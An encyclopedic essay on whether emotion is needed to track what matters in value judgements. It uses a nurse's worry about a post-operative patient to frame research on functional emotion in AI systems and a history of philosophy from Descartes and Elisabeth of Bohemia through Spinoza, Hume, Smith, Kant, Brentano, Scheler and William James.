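# Emotion and value judgement, and whether a system without affect can track what matters

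## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers study the part that emotions such as fear, pity and unease play in value judgements, which are judgements that something is good, bad or important. The Stoics held that emotions are false judgements because they treat as important things to which a wise person is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) reports that many researchers no longer see emotion as the opposite of reason. Computers have given the dispute a practical side. If software is to take over judgements that nurses, doctors and judges now make, it matters what their emotions contribute to those judgements and whether something else could do the same.

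### A nurse, a patient and a phone call

A nurse on a general ward checks on a man two days after his operation. His pulse, blood pressure, temperature and breathing are normal. He is a little paler than yesterday, he answers in fewer words, and he cannot get comfortable in bed. She feels uneasy about him and phones the doctor.

The case is invented but ordinary. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) lists signs that make nurses worry, drawn from 18 studies, including pallor, restlessness and unusual quiet. Some hospitals allow for this worry in their early warning charts, which convert vital signs into points and set a response for each score. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) describes charts with an added "worried" criterion, which lets a nurse summon help while every reading is normal.

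Her judgement involves four separate things. She notices his colour and his silence, which stand out from everything else in the room as what she should attend to. This standing out is called *salience*. She also ranks what she has noticed, putting the quiet man first even though another patient is in loud pain. Then she acts, and picking up the phone is different from concluding that somebody ought to. Finally, she is answerable for her choice. The doctor may ask why she called, and if she had not called, the man's family might ask why not.

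A machine could do some of these jobs without the rest. A camera can flag changes in skin colour without ranking them, and a program can rank patients even if nobody acts on the list. Answerability is probably the hardest job to hand over, because when an alarm fails to sound, people question the hospital or the manufacturer.

*Professional judgement* includes all four. It means using expert knowledge to decide a particular case under uncertainty, on behalf of others and while accountable to them. Definitions from within a profession can be narrower. Byrne and colleagues quote one that describes clinical judgement as a reasoning process that uses all available data and extensive knowledge to reach a clinical conclusion. That covers the nurse's expertise, but not her phone call or her obligation to account for it.

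### The words for what she feels

*Affect* is the broadest term and covers any state that is good or bad for its subject and moves the subject accordingly. The nurse's unease, the ache in her back and the low mood she brought from home are all affect. An *emotion* is an episode of affect directed at something. Her unease is an emotion because it is about this man. Her low mood is about nothing in particular, though it may still influence how he looks to her.

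Philosophers distinguish an emotion's particular object from its formal object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the particular object is whatever the person is afraid of, angry at or worried about, and the formal object is the property that the emotion implicitly ascribes to it. For fear, that property is danger. An emotion is correct in one sense, or *fitting*, when its object really has the property. The nurse's worry is fitting if the man really is in danger, say because he is bleeding internally. If instead he has only slept badly and quarrelled with his son, her worry is unfitting, even though the signs gave her good reason for it. An emotion is *warranted* when good evidence supports it, whether or not it is fitting.

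*Feeling* is the conscious, experienced side of affect, and theorists disagree about whether an emotion needs it. In *Emotional privacy*, Prégent (2026) treats felt experience as what separates emotions from beliefs, judgements and desires. According to the encyclopedia, most theorists consider feelings typical of emotions but not strictly necessary to them, though the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett are influential exceptions. The nurse might check on the man every ten minutes and snap at a colleague who delays her, all before she realises that she is worried. Separate words for affect and feeling let us describe this case without first settling whether she was already worried, and we need the same distinction when discussing machines.

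*Valence* is the positive or negative direction of an affective state, and unease has negative valence. In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams describes valence as having a sign and a degree, rising and fading with an episode, and arising whether or not anyone asks about it. Pleasant states also motivate their subject to continue or repeat something, and unpleasant states to stop or avoid it. Williams distinguishes valence from beliefs about value, and cites the psychologists Itkes and Kron, who separate *affective valence*, the pleasant or unpleasant response itself, from *semantic valence*, stored knowledge that a thing is good or bad. On her day off, the nurse still knows that internal bleeding is bad, but the knowledge does not make her uneasy.

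A *value judgement* is a judgement that something is good, bad, better, worse or important. "His pulse is 82" states a fact, whereas "The doctor should see him before the woman in bed six" is a value judgement. Much hospital vocabulary mixes the two. In the definition Byrne and colleagues adopt, a deteriorating patient is one who moves to a "worse clinical state" with a higher risk of disability or death. While the risk is a matter of fact, "worse" is a value judgement so widely shared that staff can treat deterioration as something they just measure.

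### What it takes to track what matters

Suppose the doctor comes, finds internal bleeding, and gets the man to surgery in time. The nurse was right, but being right once does not show that she can judge. Her colleague phones the doctor every night about whoever is in bed nine, because a patient once died there. The man is in bed nine tonight, so the colleague would have been right too.

The first nurse and her colleague differ in what they would have done if the man had only been tired. The first nurse might well have seen his colour return when he sat up, and not called the doctor. Her colleague would have called anyway. *Tracking what matters* means judging in a way that changes when the values at stake change, in both familiar and new cases. The first nurse can do this imperfectly and still be tracking what matters, while her colleague isn't tracking it at all, even after several lucky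 nights.

The stakes can also change while the patient's body stays the same. The same man, just as pale, silent and restless, might be dying of cancer and have asked for comfort and no further treatment. An emergency team would then subject him to needles and a crowd of strangers in his last hours, and the right response may be to call his daughter, or someone who can ease his pain. A nurse who tracks only physical decline will summon the team in both cases. High marks on familiar cases could come from habits that happen to fit them, so a fair test of value judgement, for a person or a machine, has to vary the stakes while holding the visible signs fixed, and vice versa.

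Having emotions does not guarantee that someone tracks what matters. If a nurse worries intensely about every patient on the ward, her worry does not track what matters, because it would be the same whoever was in the bed.

### Three claims about emotion

People who say that good judgement needs emotion may mean quite different things:

- Humans in fact rely on emotion when they judge value (the *causal* claim).
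- Any judge of value, human or not, must have emotion (the *constitutive* claim).
- Emotion makes judgements of value more accurate (the *reliability* claim).

Writers slide between these easily, and none of them entails another.

The causal claim is about how humans happen to judge value. Relying on a faculty for a task does not show that the task requires it or that it is the most accurate means. Nurses, for example, used to judge fever by laying a hand on the patient's forehead, but a thermometer measures temperature more accurately with no sense of touch. A defender of the constitutive claim will answer that value, unlike temperature, is not a plain fact. That may be so, but showing it takes a further argument, which evidence about how humans judge cannot supply.

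Suppose the constitutive claim is true because a being that had never suffered could not understand what "bad" means. The nurse has suffered, so she has the emotional capacity the claim requires. One night she calmly works through the warning chart, adds up the points wrongly and leaves a sick man unattended. Her verdict is mistaken, and no emotion produced it.

Even if worry is a reliable sign of trouble, nurses might not act on it. Byrne and colleagues cite research by Shearer and colleagues in which many nurses did not call the rapid response team, the emergency staff who come to a deteriorating patient's bedside, although they were concerned and knew that the patient met the criteria for calling. Worry could also be reliable without being indispensable, since a good enough blood monitor might pick out the same patients.

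The claims also need different evidence. To test the causal claim, researchers look at what happens to people's verdicts when emotion is weakened or absent. To test reliability, they have to compare verdicts with outcomes, which is harder. Douw and colleagues found that nurses worry both with and without changes in a patient's vital signs, but wrote that it was still unclear whether making worry a reason to call for help improved patients' outcomes. Their review is thus decent evidence that worry enters into nurses' judgements, but provides little evidence about how much good it does. The constitutive claim differs from the other two because one convincing example of a judge of value without emotion would refute it. In practice, people then argue about whether the supposed judge is judging or only reproducing the judgements of others.

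Whether a system without affect can track what matters also depends on whether values exist independently of our responses to them. If they do, the system might be able to track them by other means. But if being bad is fundamentally a matter of being the sort of thing that creatures like us recoil from, the system could know what is bad only through us.

### What "without emotion" can mean

The simplest case is an *affect-free system*, which has neither felt affect nor internal states that play the same role. One example is the paper chart for the modified early warning score, which many hospitals use. A heart rate between 111 and 129 beats per minute adds two points, other vital signs add their own, and a total above four means high risk. No total is good or bad for the chart. The chart still contains value judgements, but the people who chose the threshold made them, since a lower threshold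 catches more sick patients but also causes more false alarms.

An affect-free system may also have learned from people who have affect and feeling. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, built such a model on the idea that nurses who are concerned about a patient check and record more often. Using records of 63,285 intensive-care admissions in the United States, they counted each patient's entries of each type over the 24 hours ending 12 hours before death, cardiac arrest or discharge. They then fitted a logistic regression, which weights each input and converts the sum into a probability. Patients who later died or had a cardiac arrest averaged 37.5 heart-rate entries, against 24.7 for the others.

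Wan and colleagues scored their models by F-measure, which combines the share of true cases a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect model scores 1. The warning score alone reached 0.16, the counts of nurses' entries 0.19, and the two together 0.25, all of which are low. Part of the gain over the warning score alone may come from the method, because the researchers fitted the combined model to the data but used a fixed cut-off for the warning score. The number of entries is also only a rough measure of nurses' concern, since a doctor's orders or a ward's routine can raise it too.

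Still, the design shows how a system can benefit from worry that it does not have. If the nurses stopped worrying, or worried without going to the bedside, the counts would lose much of whatever information they now carry. The researchers also excluded patients receiving comfort care. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means people had already removed cases like the dying man's, where the same physical decline calls for a different response, before the model received any data.

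A different kind of system feels nothing but has internal states that play the causal role of affect. For example, a ward robot might have an internal quantity that rises when a patient drifts from his usual condition. The rise turns the robot's sensors towards him, interrupts other tasks and speeds up the call for help, and the quantity falls once somebody has come. We can describe all this without supposing that the robot feels anything. Such a state is a *functional emotion*, meaning that it plays some of the causal role of an emotion, whether or not the system feels anything.

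Researchers disagree about how much a state must do to count as an emotion. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that it must interpret situations in a context-sensitive way and reorganise processing in response, as fear narrows attention, hastens decisions and readies the body for action over the length of an episode. They don't require a body or conscious feeling. By these criteria, the imaginary robot would come close to qualifying.

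Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to classify as systems with or without affect. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what it writes and which options it prefers. They call the resulting behaviour functional emotion and do not claim that the model feels anything. They suggest that such representations could arise because a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a vast body of human writing. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing people's emotions helps with the prediction.

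That explanation supports a more deflationary reading just as well. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model could learn the relations among fear, anger, joy and shame from human text without acquiring any affect of its own. It would then be more like the program that counts nurses' entries than like the robot. Goldenberg and Gross lean the same way, since they find no sign that Claude's representations reorganise its processing as emotions do in animals. Williams concludes that studies so far have not adequately separated valence from preferences, beliefs about value or role-play. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character*, to show that the affect is the system's own, researchers would have to find states that track its history and circumstances and that the emotion concepts in its training text do not fully explain.

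## From Descartes to Kant: what the passions are for (1649–1790)

On 13 September 1645 Elisabeth of Bohemia, an exiled princess of 26 known for her mathematics, asked the philosopher René Descartes to define the passions, then the usual word for emotions. They had been writing to each other since 1643, when she pressed him on how an immaterial mind could move a body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Elisabeth, Princess of Bohemia*, he had since blamed sadness for her lingering illness, and his attempts to cure her by letter turned into a discussion of how to live.

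On 1 September, Descartes advised Elisabeth to consider without passion the value of the things we might pursue, and then choose the best. She objected that events take people who govern by surprise, and that weighing all the goods that come up in an active life would require infinite knowledge. She also saw no clear standard for weighing them. Someone who lives for himself prizes the qualities that benefit him, while someone easily stirred on behalf of others prizes usefulness to them, and each has reasons strong enough to last a lifetime. She suspected that both were using reason to endorse an unstated feeling they were born with, and asked how far to follow that feeling and how to correct it.

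If Elisabeth was right, even calm reasoning about value starts from feeling. Descartes partly conceded the point, replying in October that we must settle for a modest knowledge of the most necessary truths. He admitted that it was hard to say exactly how much reason requires us to give to the public good, but he thought that we need not be exact and that a person who satisfies his conscience can leave plenty of room for inclination. He also began work on the definition. Elisabeth commented on a draft of *The Passions of the Soul* in April 1646, and the book appeared in 1649.

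### How a passion works

Descartes thought of the body as a machine and the soul as an immaterial thing joined to it. The two act on each other through the "animal spirits", very fine, fast-moving particles of blood that run through the nerves and work the muscles. Both the spirits and the soul can push a small gland in the middle of the brain. The sequence of events he described in these terms still makes sense, although nobody now accepts the physiology.

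When a strange and frightening animal approaches a man, its image reaches the gland. If the shape is closely related to things that have hurt his body before, some of the spirits flow to the nerves that turn his back and move his legs, and others to the nerves around his heart. His blood then changes and sends fresh spirits to the brain, where they keep the same channels open and move the gland so that the soul feels fear. His legs may already be running, because the body can start to flee without the soul's help. Fear makes the soul want to flee too. The same image produces boldness in a man with a different brain or a history of fighting off such animals.

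Article 27 accordingly defines passions as perceptions, sensations or commotions of the soul that we relate particularly to the soul, and that some movement of the spirits causes, maintains and strengthens. We relate a smell to the flower, and hunger and pain to the body, so none of these is a passion, although pain is plainly a form of affect. An act of will does belong to the soul, but it is not a passion either, because the soul alone causes it.

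Because the body "maintains" a passion, people cannot simply decide to stop being afraid. The soul can ignore a faint noise by concentrating on something else, but it cannot ignore thunder, and in the same way it cannot ignore a strong passion until the blood settles. In the meantime, the will can hold back a fist raised in anger. It can also act on fear indirectly, by dwelling on reasons to think the danger is small.

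In Article 52, Descartes argues that objects arouse different passions in us only because of the different ways they can harm us, benefit us or otherwise matter to us. Two dogs of different colours that are equally likely to bite will arouse the same fear. He therefore lists the passions by going through the ways in which things can matter. An evil that befalls someone who does not deserve it arouses pity, for example, and an undeserved good arouses envy. This is close to the later idea of an emotion's formal object. He ends with six basic passions (wonder, love, hatred, desire, joy and sadness) and treats the rest as kinds or mixtures of them.

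Passions also make thoughts last. According to article 74, they are useful because they strengthen and prolong thoughts that are good for the soul to keep and might otherwise fade. A nurse who merely notes that a patient is pale may forget it two beds later, but if his colour worries her, she will keep coming back to it. Passions do harm in the same way, by prolonging a thought for too long or by prolonging one that is not worth any time.

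The clearest case is wonder, a sudden surprise that fixes the soul's attention on something rare. It can come before we know whether the thing will help or harm us. It is the only passion that involves no change in the heart or the blood, because its object is knowledge, not good or evil. Without it we would remember little of what is new to us, and Descartes says people with no natural inclination to wonder are usually very ignorant. Too much of it leaves a person standing like a statue, seeing only one side of the object, or turns him into a collector of curiosities who cannot tell trivial things from important ones.

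He then adds that once we have acquired some knowledge, we should try to free ourselves from the inclination to wonder, because deliberate attention can replace it. So he thinks that something else can do the job of at least this passion. But the replacement is incomplete, because we direct our attention to a subject when we already think it worth the trouble, while wonder draws our attention to things that nobody had thought to look for.

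In article 138 of *The Passions of the Soul*, Descartes warns that some harmful things cause no sadness at first, and some useful ones are unpleasant. Passions also nearly always make goods and evils look greater than they are, so we pursue goods and avoid evils too eagerly. Animals are misled in similar ways when they take bait or rush into a greater evil to escape a small one. Descartes concludes that we need experience and reason to judge what things are really worth.

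### Was he an enemy of emotion?

In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), Descartes concludes that the passions are all good in their nature and that we have to avoid only their misuse and excess. The last article adds that the people whom passions move most deeply can enjoy the sweetest pleasures of this life. He had already told Elisabeth of Bohemia that he was not one of the "cruel philosophers" who want a wise man to feel nothing. In a 1646 letter to his friend Pierre Chanut, he said that without passions the soul would have no reason to stay joined to its body for even one minute. He nevertheless has a reputation for hostility to the passions, and the neurologist Antonio Damasio added to it by calling his 1994 book on emotion and reasoning *Descartes' Error*.

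Descartes's reputation still has some basis, because although he likes the passions, he does not leave the final judgement of what things are worth to them. He separates the passion of love from the judgement that a thing is good, and says that such a judgement can also incline the soul towards its object without the body's help. He even allows emotions that the soul produces in itself, such as the intellectual joy of watching a sad play.

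### Do the passions inform us?

Scholars disagree about how much the passions contribute to that verdict. Lilli Alanen says they embody "a kind of instinctive, natural knowledge" of what is beneficial or harmful, and Desmond Clarke says their main function is to act as general guides. In *Never Let the Passions Be Your Guide*, Brassfield (2012) quotes both and argues that both are mistaken. On this view, the passions move us and hold our attention, but they don't inform us of good and evil and shouldn't guide us.

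The informative reading has obvious support in Descartes, who repeatedly says that passions "represent" things as good or bad. He also held that God, who does not deceive, gave us senses that are broadly reliable about what helps and harms the body, and this view extends naturally to the passions. They would then resemble eyesight, which is sometimes wrong and needs checking but is hard to do without.

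Brassfield replies that Descartes states what the passions are for in four articles and never says there that they inform us. According to those articles, passions make us want things, prepare the body and prolong thoughts. Brassfield holds that when Descartes does say passions represent things, he is speaking loosely about the thoughts they prolong. In a letter to Elisabeth, Descartes describes a town that hears of an approaching enemy. The inhabitants feel afraid only after they have judged that harm may come to them, or at least pictured it, so they cannot learn of the danger through fear. Descartes also admitted that he was long drawn to cross-eyed people because he had loved a cross-eyed girl as a child. The attraction, which lasted until he thought about the reason for it, gave him no information about their merits.

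Descartes advises a man under sudden attack to concentrate on the reasons against whatever his passion urges, even if those reasons seem weaker. This counts against the informative reading, since a guide should be most useful when there is no time to think. Training does not turn a passion into a guide either. In Brassfield's example, someone who has taught herself to enjoy exercise still needs to judge when to stop.

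The siege is a convenient example for Brassfield because news of an army arrives in words, which people have to understand before they can be afraid. The approaching animal is harder for her because Descartes mentions no judgement there, only a shape related to past injuries, and the man's fear seems to distinguish dangerous from harmless before he has thought about it. Brassfield could answer that the earlier pain made that distinction and fear merely passes it on.

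Jayasekera, in *All in Their Nature Good*, takes a position between the two. She agrees that the function of passions is to motivate, but holds that they do this by representing. Fear presents death as an extreme evil that only flight can avoid, and so seems to give the soul a reason that justifies fleeing. She calls such reasons "reasons of goodness", a phrase from Descartes. He uses it for truths, and because passions exaggerate, they can only appear to supply such reasons. She contrasts passions with bodily sensations such as thirst, which misleads people in unusual conditions like dropsy, when drinking does harm, whereas passions normally distort.

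Jayasekera concedes that passions often correctly identify the cause of harm and mislead us only about how bad it is. A nurse whose unease drew her to the right patients but made them all seem to be dying would know which patients needed attention without knowing whom to see first.

On the informative reading, a judge without passions loses evidence that reason can correct but may not be able to replace in full. On Brassfield's and Jayasekera's readings, such a judge can still reach sound verdicts, though she might forget them sooner and find them harder to act on. Neither scholar claims that reason alone is enough to reach those verdicts. Brassfield lists sense perception, past experience, pain and pleasure among the sources of our judgements about good and harm. Pain and pleasure are affect, so even on her reading, Descartes does not describe a judge wholly without affect.

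### Spinoza reverses the order

Descartes held that thinking a thing is good for us makes us love it. Baruch Spinoza reversed this in his *Ethics*, published after his death in 1677. In a note to the ninth proposition of Part III, he says that we judge a thing good because we want it, rather than wanting it because we judge it good.

Spinoza begins by claiming that everything strives, as far as it can, to go on existing. In a human being, this striving, together with awareness of it, is desire, and it is the person's essence. People judge a thing good because they desire it, and no separate faculty judges it good beforehand. That is why, he says, a miser judges a heap of money to be the best thing, and an ambitious man judges glory to be. He would therefore expect Elisabeth's two temperaments, each with its lifelong supply of reasons.

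People can still be wrong about what is good. In Part IV "good" means what we know for certain to be useful to us, and the miser may be badly mistaken about that. But Spinoza denies that a true belief can restrain a passion merely by being true. Only a stronger, opposing affect can restrain it, so knowledge of good and evil can do so only in so far as it is itself a form of joy or sadness.

Spinoza also claims that reason could lead us to do anything that a passion leads us to do. A man who lives by reason will help the unfortunate without needing pity, which Spinoza thinks is bad in itself because it is a kind of sadness. Such a man still has plenty of affect. Understanding brings him joy, and his desires arise from that understanding instead of from whatever happens to strike him. On this account, a being that strove for nothing could not find anything good for itself, though it might work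 out what is useful to beings that do strive.

### Hume and Smith: feeling, and how to correct it

David Hume made the best-known case for feeling in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason can only trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discover causes and effects. A merchant uses arithmetic to work out what he owes, but the result moves him only because he wants to settle his debts. Likewise, knowing that a fire will burn him makes no difference to someone who does not mind being burned. Hume called reason the "slave of the passions" because it finds the means to ends that passion must supply. He also denied that passions represent the world, saying that being angry no more represents something than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

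Hume then argued that moral verdicts do not come from reason alone, because they move people to act and to hold back, which reason alone cannot do. He also argued that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will find motives, intentions and a death, but no further fact that is its wrongness. In his view, you find the wrongness only when you look into yourself and notice your disapproval.

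The first argument depends on the premise that moral verdicts move us by themselves. This is open to doubt, since people sometimes seem to judge that they ought to act and then do nothing. Hume can reply that a stronger passion got in the way, or that the verdict moved them too gently for anyone to notice. He holds that many of our motives are calm passions, which disturb us so little that we mistake them for reason. This reply is hard to test, because it lets him count almost any cool decision as a case of feeling.

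Hume recognised that uncorrected feeling is a poor guide to character. We feel more warmly towards a loyal servant than towards Marcus Brutus, the Roman who helped to kill Caesar, but we do not conclude that the servant has the finer character. We correct for the distance, as we do when a far-off tower looks small, by considering each man from a common point of view and asking how his character affects the people around him. Hume admits that our feelings do not always follow the correction. The verdict can therefore differ from what the judge feels at the time, and someone might learn to give corrected verdicts while feeling very little. Hume would reply that there would be no verdicts to correct if nobody had first felt something.

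His friend Adam Smith developed the correction into something like a method in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759, revised until 1790). We judge another person's anger by imagining ourselves in his situation. If we come to feel about as angry as he does, we approve of his anger as suited to its cause. We judge ourselves by imagining an "impartial spectator", an onlooker who knows the facts and has no stake in them, and asking whether he could go along with what we feel and intend to do.

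Smith tests this on a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man expresses his sorrow and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of letting a hundred million people die to save his finger. His sympathy for them is too feeble to explain this, so Smith attributes it to the spectator within, who shows him that he is only one of the multitude. Smith also calls this spectator reason and conscience, but he insists that our first perceptions of right and wrong come from feeling. General rules, he says, sum up what we have found ourselves approving of in particular cases.

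The method works best against partiality. It works less well against a mistake that everyone shares, since people build their imagined spectator partly from those they live among. Smith saw this problem himself, and his example was the ancient Greek practice of leaving unwanted infants outside to die. Long custom had made it seem so normal that even Greek philosophers defended it.

### Kant gives the verdict to reason

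Immanuel Kant thought that feeling could not be the standard. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that feelings vary endlessly in degree from person to person, so they cannot provide one measure of good and evil, and nobody can use his own to judge for everyone else. He asks instead whether we could will the principle of our action as a law for all. Suppose a man wants to borrow money by promising to repay it, knowing that he cannot. He can work out, without feeling anything about the lender, that if everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises and his own plan would become impossible.

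In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant says that recognising the moral law strikes down our self-conceit, which hurts, and that this produces respect for the law. Respect is a feeling caused by reason. It plays no part in deciding what is right and only moves us to act once we know. A being without senses or inclinations would not need this feeling, because nothing in it would resist the law. So Kant thinks a being could judge right and wrong without emotion, but that human beings need at least one feeling to act morally.

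Kant's claim is narrower than it may seem, because he distinguishes moral good and evil from well-being and woe, which depend on how things feel to us. He says that a patient feels an operation as an ill, yet the patient and everyone else judge it good by reason. To weigh the pain against the benefit, they must know what the pain is like for the patient, and the test of universal law does not supply that knowledge. The test also does not identify the facts that call for a decision; a nurse, for example, must notice the quiet man in the corner before testing a principle about him.

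Kant said in the *Groundwork* that applying moral laws takes judgement sharpened by experience. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he went further and made cultivating compassion an indirect duty. He wrote that we should not avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or the places where the poor live, because nature gave us the painful feelings we experience there so that they could do what the thought of duty alone might not.

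## Emotion as the experience of value (1874–1939)

Writers from Descartes to Kant had mostly asked what the passions do for us, and Hume denied that they represent anything. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Franz Brentano argued that every mental act is directed at an object, as hearing is directed at a sound and joy at whatever we are glad about. On this view anger is about something, much as a belief is, and we can ask whether the anger is correct.

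### Love that is correct

Brentano took up that question in January 1889, in a lecture to the Vienna Law Society. The jurist Rudolf von Jhering had told the same society a few years earlier that no moral law holds for everyone at all times. Brentano replied that there is such a law, and that we come to know it through feeling.

In *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1902), the English edition of the lecture, Brentano sorts mental acts into ideas, judgements and emotions, and counts every act of will among the emotions. An idea, such as the thought of a golden mountain, is neither correct nor incorrect. But if one person affirms that the mountain exists and another denies it, one of them is correct. Brentano says the same about loving and hating, by which he means being for or against something. He calls a thing true when it is correct to affirm it, and good when it is correct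 to love it.

People love many things that do not deserve it, as misers love money, so we need a way to recognise correct love. Brentano again starts from belief. We hold many beliefs blindly, including prejudices from childhood, and although some are true, nothing in the belief itself shows it. Other beliefs are self-evident, such as my belief that I am now hearing a sound. Confidence does not distinguish the two kinds, since people hold prejudices without any doubt.

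Our liking for certain foods is similarly blind, and if another species hated them we would call it a matter of taste. But Brentano thinks that if this species loved error for its own sake and hated understanding, we would say that it loved something bad, because we experience our own love of understanding as correct.

According to Jonas Olson's *Brentano's Metaethics*, we are supposed to notice this by comparing our love of a piece of knowledge with an imagined hatred of it and finding that the love has a feature the hatred lacks. Since we love it simply as knowledge, we can extend the verdict to knowledge in general. Someone who accepts on another person's word that knowledge is good may be right, but Brentano would call the judgement blind and deny that it is knowledge. A being that had never loved or hated anything could therefore hold true opinions about value only second-hand.

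It is much harder to say what makes love correct. Olson shows that usefulness does not make it correct. He imagines an evil demon who will torture us unless we love him for his own sake. We then have an excellent reason to love the demon, but he is still not good, and loving him is not correct. Brentano offers no further analysis, because he thinks we can understand correctness only by experiencing it.

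The error-loving species might report the same experience about its love of error, and Brentano has no independent check. The difficulty is easy to miss in his examples, since hardly anyone disputes that understanding is better than error or joy better than sadness. He admitted that the criterion fails in more contested cases. He could find no experience that settles whether an act of understanding is better than an act of noble love, and he took philosophers' disagreement as confirmation that there isn't one. He also admitted that some goods may never arouse this kind of love in us, in which case we could not know that they are good.

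In a 1903 review, the English philosopher G. E. Moore called Brentano's *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* better on the basic principles of ethics than any other book he knew. But he complained that Brentano had hardly examined rightness, on which his theory depends. We can find love in our experience by attending to it, but Moore denied that the rightness of that love is also part of the experience. He also thought that a beautiful lifeless object could deserve love without being good in itself. The objection about rightness is more serious, because if we do not feel that a love is right, feeling only gives us something to assess, and we need some other capacity to assess it.

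### Sensing values

On Olson's reading of Brentano, someone who loves knowledge is aware only of knowledge, not of a further property of goodness. Alexius Meinong, who had studied with Brentano in Vienna, came to think that feelings do present such properties. His *On Emotional Presentation* (1917) compares feelings with sensations. We can call the sky blue because a visual sensation presents its colour, and we can call it beautiful because a feeling presents its beauty. We still have to judge whether the sky has the property presented, and we may decide that it does not. This explains how someone can know that a spider is harmless and still find it frightening.

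We can usually tell who is seeing a colour wrongly, because we know a good deal about the eye and about which lighting distorts colours, and because most observers agree. We have no equally good way to tell whose feelings are mistaken. Supporters of the comparison might also not welcome its implication that a being without feeling might learn to identify values by other signs. A colour-blind electrician can identify a red wire with an instrument, because people who see colours have already matched its readings to colour names. A being without feeling would similarly rely on beings with feelings to match the signs to values.

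Max Scheler gave the most detailed account of values as things we feel, in *Formalism in Ethics* (1913–16). He wrote it against Kant, who had ruled out feeling as the standard of good and evil. Poellner (2016), in *Phenomenology and the Perceptual Model of Emotion*, reconstructs the view that Scheler shared with the later French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. On this view, we experience hunger as a state of our own, but when a colleague's reply strikes us as mean-spirited, the meanness seems to belong to the reply. We also feel that it ought not to be so. When we feel that something is good, we feel that it deserves to exist, and this moves us to protect it without any thought about duty. An "empty" judgement of value, which we make in words without this experience, need not move us.

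Scheler held that we feel some values as higher than others. He ranked the agreeable and the disagreeable lowest, followed by the values of life, such as health and vigour, then those of the mind, such as beauty, justice and knowledge, and finally the holy. He thought higher values last longer and satisfy us more deeply, and that we can share them without dividing them. For example, two people can both enjoy the whole of a painting, but they have to split a loaf of bread.

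A person can be blind to part of this order, as when someone sees a cathedral only as a cold building. Scheler's younger colleague Dietrich von Hildebrand described several kinds of value blindness in the early 1920s. In one of them, a man understands that betrayal is wrong but fails to see that what he is about to do is a betrayal, because he wants to do it. William James gave a different example in *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings*. A dog may be full of goodwill towards its owner and still not understand why he sits staring at a book when he could be throwing sticks. The dog's emotions do not give it access to what matters to a reader.

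The idea of value blindness is easy to abuse, because anyone who disputes the ranking can be dismissed as unable to see it. Scheler's own record is also a reason for caution. In 1915 he published a book celebrating the spiritual greatness of war, and of Germany's war in particular. His feelings presumably seemed to him to reveal real values, but he later distanced himself from the book.

Scheler also separated the feeling of a value from our emotional response to it. On a common reading, a tired judge can feel the injustice of what a witness describes without becoming indignant. Scheler made a similar distinction in his book on sympathy, pointing out that a cruel man grasps his victim's pain and enjoys it. The philosopher Kevin Mulligan takes Scheler to mean that feeling a value comes first and is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and that emotions follow as reactions. Poellner thinks this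 misreads an inconsistent text. He argues that Scheler meant to separate emotions directed at objects from mere bodily feelings, and that the indignation itself is how we perceive the injustice.

On either reading, a being that feels nothing cannot perceive values. It could state correctly that cruelty is bad, much as a man blind from birth can state that blood is red, but the judgement would be empty and would not by itself move it to act. The readings differ over a judge who has no emotions but can still feel values in Mulligan's sense. On Mulligan's reading, she would see what mattered even though nothing ever pleased or upset her. If Poellner is right, Scheler's account does not allow for such a judge.

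### The bear and the empty world

In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), James argues that emotions are feelings of bodily changes, which makes emotion look much less like a source of knowledge. On his account, the sight of a bear directly sets off changes in the heart, breathing and muscles, and fear is our feeling of those changes. We normally suppose instead that we run because we feel afraid. To test his theory, James asks us to imagine strong fear and then take away every bodily sensation, such as the pounding heart and weak limbs. He thinks no fear would be left. A century later, the theory influenced Antonio Damasio's account of how bodily signals affect decisions.

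James thought, however, that we could still make value judgements without the bodily changes. We might still see the bear and "judge it best to run". Grief would be only the knowledge that something deplorable had happened, and rage only a cool judgement that somebody deserved punishment. He even suspected that experts judge best when they feel little. In Venice, he watched an English couple sit for over an hour in front of Titian's *Assumption*, full of a sentiment that he thought would have sickened the painter. But he added that an expert critic's reasons would horrify an ordinary visitor because they had so little human significance. One well-placed patch of colour could matter more to the critic than everything the picture showed.

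According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a major difficulty for James is that we can justify emotions as well as explain them. I can justify my anger by pointing to your contemptuous tone, but I cannot justify the taste of chocolate in that way. James worried more about a 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who had lost all sensation except in one eye and one ear. The boy's doctor reported that his patient still showed shame, grief, anger and fear. James replied that the boy might have shown the outward signs without feeling anything, and admitted that only questioning such a patient could settle the matter.

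By the time of his lectures on religion, published as *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, James (1902) was giving emotion a much larger role. He asks us to imagine the world without any of the emotion it now inspires in us, hopeful or fearful. He thinks we can hardly do it, but that in such a world "no one portion of the universe would then have importance beyond another". He concludes that the spectator's mind gives the world its value, as coloured lights give a stage set its colour.

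This doesn't contradict what he said about the bear, because the two cases remove different things. The man who judges it best to run has lost his bodily agitation but still wants to stay alive. If he also lost every hope and preference, being eaten would matter no more to him than any other event.

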